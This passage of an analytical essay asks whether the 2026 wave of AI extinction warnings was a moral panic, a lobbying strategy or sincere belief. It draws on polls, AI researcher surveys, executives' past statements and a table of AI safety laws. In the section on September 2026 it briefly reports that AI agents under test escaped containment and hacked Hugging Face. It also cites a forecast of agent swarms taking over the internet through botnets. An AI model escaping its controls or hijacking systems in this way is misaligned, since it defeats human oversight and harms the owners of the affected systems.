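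Goode and Ben-Yehuda find the elite account the least convincing. They think the public usually provides the anxiety and organised groups give it direction.

Howard Becker had already described the people in these groups as "moral entrepreneurs" in *Outsiders* (1963). Some are crusaders, who want a new rule because they think an evil is going unchecked. Becker considered the typical crusader sincere, if self-righteous, but noticed that crusades attract allies with other motives. Some industrialists supported Prohibition because they wanted more manageable workers. He also mentioned a rumour that Nevada's gambling businesses supported the opponents of legal gambling in California, the kind of alliance Yandle described two decades later.

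Becker's other moral entrepreneurs are the people who enforce the rule once the crusade has won. A police officer may not care much about what a particular rule forbids, but enforcing it is his job. His agency has to persuade whoever funds it both that the problem is still serious and that its work is succeeding. The same pressure would apply to an AI regulator or a company that audits AI models. Its staff would have a reason to keep attention on AI risk even if they never lied and had no opinion about extinction.

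In *The Political Economy of Hatred* (2005), the economist Edward Glaeser models politicians who tell voters hostile stories about a group, such as a racial minority, when the stories discredit a rival whose policies would help that group. Opponents of redistribution gain from hatred of a poor minority, and supporters gain from hatred of a rich one. The stories work through repetition and needn't be true.

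Voters could check the stories, but they have little reason to. Suppose a voter who believes a false story will support a policy that would cost her $10,000, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Finding out the truth before she votes is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. In Glaeser's model, people investigate when a mistake would harm them personally, for example because they trade with the group the story is about.

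The model is about hatred of people, so it fits hostile stories about AI executives better than fear of AI itself. It also applies to both sides. A politician who wants to regulate AI companies gains if voters think their founders are reckless billionaires, and one who opposes regulation gains if voters think the people warning about AI are cranks. Voters have little personal reason to check either story. Those who use chatbots have a reason to find out whether the answers are accurate, but using a chatbot won't tell them much about whether some future system will escape human control.

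### Eight days in September 2026

The public already had something to worry about by early September. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped containment, and the resulting hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had become a viral story. What followed was unusually quick:

- **Tuesday 8 September.** Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That night Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had reported both statements by the next morning.
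- **Wednesday 9 September.** The resignation dominated the news. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic.
- **Thursday 10 September.** Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported further support from the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks and from Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".
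- **Saturday 12 September.** Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.
- **By Wednesday 16 September.** Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, had called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had safety rules, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported. President Trump played the fears down.

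Coxon's post passed 150 million views. Constantin says Coxon was at Anthropic for about four months, but a conservative site says six weeks.

This looks like a cascade. Coxon spoke first, a colleague backed him within hours, more senior people followed, and the heads of three companies had joined in by the middle of the next week. Marks wrote that AI developers in general believe their technology could cause extinction, and that the more senior ones tend to worry more. If Marks is right, Coxon may have made it easier for people to say what they already thought. He can't have revealed much, though, because Amodei and others had been publishing similar warnings for years.

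The speakers might also have been reacting to the same evidence. If five people each smell smoke and leave a building one after another, they aren't in a cascade. Christiano said that recent progress had made him see a meaningful risk. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. His essay may not have been a response to Coxon. The French magazine Le Grand Continent published the full text online the same evening, in Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026), with an estimated reading time of 31 minutes. Amodei could have written something that long in four days, but he may well have started earlier.

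Of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's accounts, the interest-group account best fits the start of the episode. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were specialists below the top of their companies, speaking about their own field. The elite account fits less well, because Coxon attacked both of his former employers and because the elites disagreed with each other. Altman, Musk and Amodei wanted to slow down, while the president and the Pentagon official saw no need for alarm.

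Company leaders didn't start the cascade, but they could still have steered it. Four days after Coxon said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, Anthropic's head, Amodei, proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. A sincere executive would have had much the same reasons to publish that week as an insincere one, so judging whether he and his fellow executives believe their own warnings requires other evidence.

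Many people spread the warning without believing it, and most of them weren't exploiting it. Journalists reported it because it was news. Critics spread it too. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, Stauffer (2026) suggested that the warnings might be publicity timed to match a push for regulation, and in doing so told a conservative audience about Coxon's prediction. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which people found a statement more believable simply because they had heard it before. Karpf quotes the writer Ryan Broderick's view that the AI industry wants people to keep talking about AI in this way. If he is right, an article denouncing the hype may help the industry almost as much as an advertisement would.

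### Did the public change its mind?

Many Americans were afraid before Coxon resigned. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First asked 2,064 adults about the same danger for Politico between 13 and 15 September, the week after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought that outcome almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, a total of 63%.

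The second question was easier to say yes to, because someone can see a moderate risk of a disaster without thinking it likely. The ten-point difference between the two polls therefore doesn't show that Coxon and Amodei raised fear by that much. Between those polls, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. If the three polls were directly comparable, fear would have halved in eight months and then more than doubled in just over three. Differences in wording and samples are a much more plausible explanation.

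Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure does not measure how likely they think that is, since a person can be very concerned about something she thinks improbable because the outcome would be terrible.

The best comparison uses a question that Quinnipiac asked in both March and September. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since March, a period that included the events involving Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei, but a question about daily life might miss a change in fears of extinction.

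Other polls suggest that worry about AI is rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey from 18 to 21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week's warnings. But worry was already growing before September. In a Gallup poll (2026) published before Coxon resigned, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% a year earlier.

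The increase may also be concentrated in one political camp. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals, but has barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. This fits Kuran and Sunstein's expectation that cascades would spread through one group and leave another untouched, because people mostly listen to those they already trust. But the figures would look the same if liberals had simply become warier of a technology that a Republican president was promoting.

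The September warnings may have changed how much people thought about AI more than what they believed about it. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. A cascade could make AI a priority for these voters without changing their minds about the danger. Jain could test this by asking the same questions again. If the share naming AI has risen well above 6% and the share who think extinction likely is still near 27%, the warnings mainly reminded people of a fear they already had.

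Most people don't seem to have dismissed the warnings as a sales pitch. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who talk about extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person can consistently think that an executive is sincerely frightened of his own product and that he shouldn't be in charge of it.

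### Was it a moral panic?

*Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) is one of the fullest cases that the alarm exceeded the danger. Sharp, who writes about technology and calls himself a relative outsider to it, thinks some anxiety about AI is rational but finds the conversation after Coxon's resignation absurd and irresponsible. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and the kind of panic he describes can spread without anyone exploiting it. He sees AI researchers as sincere zealots who live in an echo chamber, publicise every scrap of evidence for their fears, and frighten people who are too busy to notice the pattern.

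Sharp supports this by arguing that a biological weapon that kills billions of people would be very hard to make in practice, that launching a nuclear weapon requires several humans to cooperate, and that an AI couldn't erase everyone's savings because banks keep backups that aren't connected to any network. He also points to past false alarms. In 2019, for example, Amodei and others at OpenAI believed that GPT-2, a primitive ancestor of today's chatbots, was too dangerous to release.

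The usual reply is that calling this a moral panic assumes what is in dispute. A panic is by definition out of proportion to the danger, so the critic first has to know how large the danger is. For some scares, researchers can find out. They can check whether newspapers exaggerated a wave of muggings, for example, by comparing the coverage with crime figures. But nobody has figures for how often advanced AI wipes out a species, and Hubinger and Sharp disagree about how large that danger is.

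Goode and Ben-Yehuda list four signs of a panic besides disproportion: widespread concern, hostility towards some group, broad agreement that the threat is real, and a tendency to flare up and die down quickly. September had plenty of concern and at least some hostility. But a justified alarm could look the same. People living below a failing dam would be worried, angry with the engineers and mostly in agreement, and they would calm down quickly once someone repaired it.

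So Sharp's case rests mainly on his claims about weapons, banks and past predictions, which would be just as strong if he had never mentioned anyone's state of mind. The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to trust Amodei's forecasts less, but it is weak evidence against a forecast about far more capable systems. Several years without a catastrophe also can't refute someone who puts the chance of one at 10 to 25%, as Sharp says Amodei has. Sharp complains that such fears are unfalsifiable, but Amodei makes a more specific prediction in his essay, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). "Could be capable" leaves him some room, but by September 2027 it should be clearer whether he or Sharp was closer to the truth.

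## Do AI company leaders believe their own warnings?

Amodei, Altman and Musk each called for or welcomed a slowdown in September 2026, and each sells the technology he was warning about. Critics have offered three explanations that don't require any of them to be frightened. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists them:

- Advertising: an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run your office.
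- Distraction: a newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for stories about plagiarism or water use.
- Regulatory capture: if AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments may let a few big, well-connected companies build it and ban everyone else.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks all three are clearly false. He isn't neutral, since he has written about AI risk for years and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity. But most of his evidence is easy to check.

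Each explanation could also be true of a leader who sincerely believes the warnings. Someone who is terrified of the technology their company builds can still notice when warning about it helps sales.

### Sacks against Anthropic

A White House adviser made the regulatory-capture version of the accusation in October 2025. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 14 October 2025). Sacks also blamed the company for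 a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

California had just passed SB 53, a law that makes large AI developers publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed a state law only because Congress was slow. He preferred a single federal standard with thresholds to protect startups, and compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine.

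This answers one part of the charge. SB 53 covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains, so most startups don't have to obey it. The reply doesn't answer the accusation of fear-mongering, and it's hard to see how Clark could have done so, since saying he is afraid wouldn't help against a claim that he is faking it. Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of whether it wants to shut out competitors, but a company's leaders can lobby for convenient rules and still be frightened.

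Sacks had interests of his own. 404 Media thought Clark's essay self-serving, but added that the accusation would be more convincing from someone other than Sacks or Musk, who had supported Sacks online, since both had AI businesses or investments to protect. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, similarly argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the claim that AI safety is a corporate "psyop", which spread among accounts attacking AI safety advocates after Coxon resigned. Johnston also has an interest in the dispute, because he runs the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, and none of these interests show what Clark believes.

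### Would the strategy work?

Alexander argues that these plots, if real, "would be incredibly dumb". He has a point about regulatory capture. One of the president's advisers publicly attacked Anthropic over its warnings, and later that month Amodei published a long statement listing ways the company supported Trump. An executive who cared only about good relations with the government might have avoided warning about AI risk.

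The theory that the warnings are advertising looks less foolish. Karpf notes that Matt Levine, a financial columnist at Bloomberg, keeps pointing out how good a sales pitch it is for Altman to say his technology might end the world. Investors may take such a warning as a sign that the technology is powerful, even if it makes voters think it is dangerous. Companies also sometimes adopt dumb strategies, so somebody might have tried even a plot that was bound to fail.

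Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various dangers worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than extinction did.

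These experiments are good evidence that readers can worry about two things at once. They are weaker evidence about legislatures, where a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on deepfakes. They also measured only how the headlines affected readers, so they can't show what effect executives hoped for. An executive who did hope to distract readers, though, would have had little success.

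### What did they say before they had companies?

Amodei was worried about AI well before he had anything to sell, which suggests that his fear is not a sales pitch. Alexander links to a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a debate about strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others who worried about AI. Amodei was not working in the technology industry at the time. OpenAI was founded two years later, and Anthropic eight years later.

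The remedy Amodei proposed in September 2026, when he called on the industry to slow down, is old too. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate as their number grew, because he feared they would otherwise race each other and neglect safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. The idea apparently annoyed Amodei's bosses. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

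The evidence that Altman believes his own warnings is weaker. In February 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he emailed Musk to propose a new AI lab, and they announced OpenAI that December. Because the proposal came so soon after the post, he may already have had a project in mind when he wrote it.

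Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on keeping AI safe. He didn't found his own AI company, xAI, until 2023, but he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, so he already had some connection to the industry when he gave the warning.

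Early statements are strong evidence about where a belief came from. Amodei's views in 2013 are hard to attribute to the price of Anthropic's shares, and they easily explain his decision to found the company. Early statements are weaker evidence about whether, or why, someone still holds the belief. A leader who stopped believing in the danger in 2022 might keep warning about it because customers and legislators had come to expect it. Another might still believe in it partly because, as von Hippel and Trivers would predict, having several billion dollars at stake makes him less willing to reconsider.

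### Do people without a stake agree?

Alexander claims that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. He relies on a series of surveys run by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, and cites the edition reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024). According to Alexander, over half of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 72% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

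The previous year's edition was larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They offered a $50 reward, kept the invitation vague about the subject, and promised to anonymize the results. They received 2,778 responses (15%).

Grace and colleagues randomly gave some participants one of three questions about a catastrophe, which they defined as "human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

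| What is the probability of… | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing the catastrophe? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| humans failing to control advanced AI, and this causing the catastrophe? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing the catastrophe within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question, so "over half" would have been true for only some wordings.

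The answers aren't quite consistent. Failure to control AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet it got the higher median. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the numbers are clearly rough, and Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

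The comparison between academics and company researchers is more useful for judging sincerity than the size of their estimates. Both groups had a median of 5%. They answered in private and were paid $50 whatever they wrote. If the talk of extinction were a company line that staff didn't believe, we would expect company researchers to give lower figures than academics in private. The result doesn't show what executives believe, since they were probably a tiny part of the sample. The medians could also match because optimistic people are drawn to industry and then hear more about the danger once they arrive, and the two effects might cancel out.

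Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If many sceptics did the same, those who remained would be unusually worried. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the survey, also has an interest in the subject, having given large sums to AI safety research.

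Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and she and her colleagues looked for bias in who responded but found none that would change the results much. On a separate question that 2,704 people answered, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Even if everyone who ignored the survey put the chance at zero, that leaves about 1,560 published researchers who gave at least 5%, most of whom have no AI company to promote.

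Other surveys point the same way. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and those least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning about the danger might make people worry, or people who worry might be more likely to learn about it. Grace and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting their finding that respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for the rest.

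Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys may have differed considerably in their questions and respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain.

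### Was Hinton an outsider?

The most famous people Alexander cites are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. He writes that neither "was affiliated with a major AI company". This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years. Alexander mentions two sentences earlier that Hinton quit his job there in 2023 to warn people about the danger.

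It is a mistake to count Hinton as an outsider, because he worked for Google. His departure is evidence that someone at an AI company was willing to leave, not that people who never worked for one are worried. He probably gave up little by leaving, since he was 75 and had sold his own startup to Google a decade before. Bengio is a better example of an outsider because he spent his career at the University of Montreal, although he also co-founded an AI company, Element AI, and now leads a nonprofit that raises money to build safer AI.

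Alexander adds in brackets that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, presumably to hint that the only one of the three with a large stake is the one who sees no danger. But LeCun was dismissing the danger years before he founded that company. If early statements count as evidence of Amodei's sincerity, they should count as evidence of LeCun's too.

### Who has paid to speak?

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and he refused to sign, although Alexander reports that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it, so he lost much less than he had risked. His refusal is still evidence of sincerity, because he made it when he expected that it could cost him the shares. He went on to found the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development,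 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. A small nonprofit is an unlikely choice for someone who risked $2 million because he expected to make more by frightening people.

Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, though they hadn't yet vested. He had spent three years training models at two of the leading companies, so he could expect other offers, but few employers are keen to hire someone who has just accused his last two of risking everyone's lives.

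Coxon is most useful as a witness to what other people say in private. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than with colleagues. If this is true, they are doing nearly the opposite of what they are accused of, because a company inventing a danger to sell its product would save its most frightening language for the public. But this is only one person's account, and an executive also has reasons to sound worried in private at a company where many people took the job to prevent a catastrophe.

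Talking about a sacrifice is much easier than making one. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so once Anthropic went public. The question was fair, because nobody can offer Thomas that trade to test his claim.

Employees also risked little more than an awkward conversation by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In this July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask their own employers to stop. The signatures still show that concern was common inside the companies two months before Coxon made it famous.

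According to Alexander, dozens of others have left AI companies and campaigned against the danger. One is Paul Christiano, who quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit for alignment research and backed Coxon's warning in September. These cases are a skewed sample, since an engineer who leaves because he finds talk of extinction silly is unlikely to get news coverage. They are good evidence that the people who resigned were sincere, but only indirect evidence about the executives who stayed.

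### Do the companies act on the warnings?

A leader who believes that his product might kill everyone should sometimes be willing to lose money over it. Anthropic promised to do so in September 2023, when it published a policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement gathered over 1,000 signatures within a week.

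Twelve days after that statement appeared, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

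The delay probably won't make much difference to the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's other research and everyone else's work continue during the delay.

But a useless sacrifice can still be sincere. Six weeks is a significant delay in a race where companies release new models every few months. The halt on releases may be a bigger sacrifice, because it delays products that customers would pay for. But Anthropic also had something to gain from looking careful, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just faced a wave of criticism. Outsiders don't know whether the model would have been ready to train on time anyway. A cynical leader in Amodei's position might have accepted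 a six-week delay in exchange for the headlines.

The retreat in February is no easier to interpret. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers include Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, points out that every company is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if his rivals lead the race and 17% if his own company does. He will be frightened but race anyway. An executive who never thinks about catastrophes and only wants a bigger share of the market will race too. We would therefore expect either of them to abandon a promise to pause.

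Together, the two decisions suggest that Anthropic will make a modest sacrifice for safety at a time it chooses, but won't commit in advance to a large one. A much better test would be whether the company kept waiting after a competitor overtook it during a delay.

### Believers, mixed actors and Karpf's objection

Every head of a leading AI company has a fortune or a career that depends on AI. If they believe their warnings, they are therefore mixed actors, with both a sincere concern and a personal stake. Tests of belief can't distinguish a mixed actor from a believer with no shares, because both would give the same answers to an anonymous survey and sound equally worried in private. Telling them apart requires financial records, which are much easier to obtain than evidence of what someone believes.

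It's harder to find out whether someone with mixed motives would keep up the warnings without the money. That requires looking at a time when the person had no financial stake. Amodei's record from 2013 covers a time before he had one, and Kokotajlo and Coxon have given theirs up. A delayed training run doesn't test this, because it leaves Amodei's stake in Anthropic the same size.

On the evidence so far, Amodei is probably not simply an exploiter. The evidence on Altman and Musk is less clear, partly because they made their early statements closer to the time of their first AI investments. Alexander is right that the cruder versions of the charge don't fit the record, but the question is harder than he says. His evidence is about whether leaders invented the fear, and a leader who was sincerely afraid in 2013 could still time his announcements to suit a share sale in 2026.

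Karpf doesn't doubt the leaders' sincerity, but writes that "just because *they* believe *it* doesn't mean *we* should believe *them*". He considers them ideologues, and thinks each has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company building superintelligence first. He predicts that Altman, Musk and Amodei will say whatever suits their immediate interests and abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient.

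Karpf can call these leaders sincere and also think they say whatever suits them, because he is talking about two kinds of statement. They can be honest about their fears but unreliable about their promises, and their fears may even make their promises less reliable. If you think humanity will survive only if your company wins, breaking a commitment to pause starts to look like a duty. Anthropic's decision in February fits this description fairly well, and the delay in November fits it less well. Karpf was writing seven months after the February decision, so he can't claim to have predicted it.

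Karpf's reason for dismissing the fears themselves, that Rationalists have talked each other into extreme beliefs, is weaker. It might explain why Coxon, Hubinger and their colleagues agree so readily, and it is a good reason not to count them as independent witnesses. But it doesn't explain the survey, because the thousands of people who publish at the main AI conferences are mostly not Rationalists, and close to half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Karpf could reply that the typical researcher's estimate was only 5 or 10%, and that a figure as far above it as Kokotajlo's 80% is what he means by an extreme belief.

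## Have AI companies used safety rules against their competitors?

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen argued, in an essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, that AI would save the world if governments let people build it. He used Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to explain why so many people wanted rules instead. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are executives who expect to profit from regulation that would "form a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023) and shut out startups and open-source software.

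Andreessen thinks the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right, because Baptists are naive and bootleggers are cynical operators. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but according to Andreessen, the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

The banks' growth doesn't show that they shaped the law to their advantage. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had each bought a troubled competitor during the crisis, before the Act passed. Andreessen would need to show that big banks lobbied for provisions that hurt smaller ones, and that they would have grown less without those provisions, but he doesn't show either.

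He also has money at stake. His firm invests in AI startups, and the essay closes by promising that the firm will back as many AI engineers as it can. Fortune (2023) reported that he made the same argument a month later on a podcast his firm sponsored. Andreessen writes that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for fostering panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite him as an example of a businessman whose accusations of capture seem to serve his own interests. But Andreessen also says that impugning people's motives isn't enough. He's right, and his theory makes predictions that anyone can check.

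### What the theory predicts

If Andreessen is right, large AI developers should support expensive rules more strongly than their smaller competitors do. The large developers' lobbyists should ask for low thresholds and few exemptions, so that the rules apply to as many rivals as possible. The laws that pass should cost small developers more, relative to their size, than large ones.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains why a big AI developer might be tempted to use safety rules against its competitors. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen roughly 80% since 2023. A company in such a market would welcome some protection. The institute thinks such a company needn't be cynical, since its staff may share the campaigners' worries. But the institute gives no example of an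 AI company that lobbied for a costly rule to hurt a rival.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but doubts this part of the case against one. It finds that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, although they have often made good use of existing rules. It expects more pressure from people whose work AI threatens, such as teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies. A radiologists' association that called for a ban on AI diagnosis in the name of patient safety would be a bootlegger from outside the AI industry.

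### Who can afford the paperwork?

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to employ a safety team and pay for an annual audit, at a total cost of $5 million a year regardless of the developer's size. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.025%.

The big company might even profit from the law. If startups would otherwise take $30 million a year of its profits, and the law drives them out of business, the company gains $25 million a year after paying $5 million for its own audit. To maximize profit, it should support the law even if its executives think the audits are useless.

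An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would keep the startups in business, so the big company would pay $5 million a year without driving them out. It might still hope to slow down a mid-sized rival. A competitor with revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, which is 20 times the big company's share but unlikely to ruin the competitor. Whether a bootlegger would want a rule therefore depends largely on the rule's threshold.

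The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows that regulation can favor large companies over small ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised a standard measure of market concentration by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share.

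The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising. Big technology companies had also lobbied to weaken the regulation, so Google and Facebook were not bootleggers in this case, even if they profited from it. The GDPR is also an imperfect guide to AI safety laws because it applies to small companies too, with only minor concessions.

### The record on named laws

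Most AI safety laws cover developers based partly on how many calculations they used to train a model. A common threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Many laws also have a test based on money.

| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | OpenAI lobbied to soften it; the French startup Mistral sought an exemption |
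| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta. For: Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic after amendments |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | For: Anthropic. Against: OpenAI, Meta |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53, after amendments | For the final version: OpenAI, Anthropic. Against: Andreessen's firm |
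| Ten-year ban on state AI rules (failed in 2025) | State AI rules, whatever the size of the company | For: lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Against: Anthropic |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and spending | Anthropic circulated a weaker draft of its own |
| Senate Commerce Committee talks (September 2026) | Still under negotiation | For: OpenAI. Sceptical: Anthropic |
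| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Developers of advanced models | Too new for a lobbying record |

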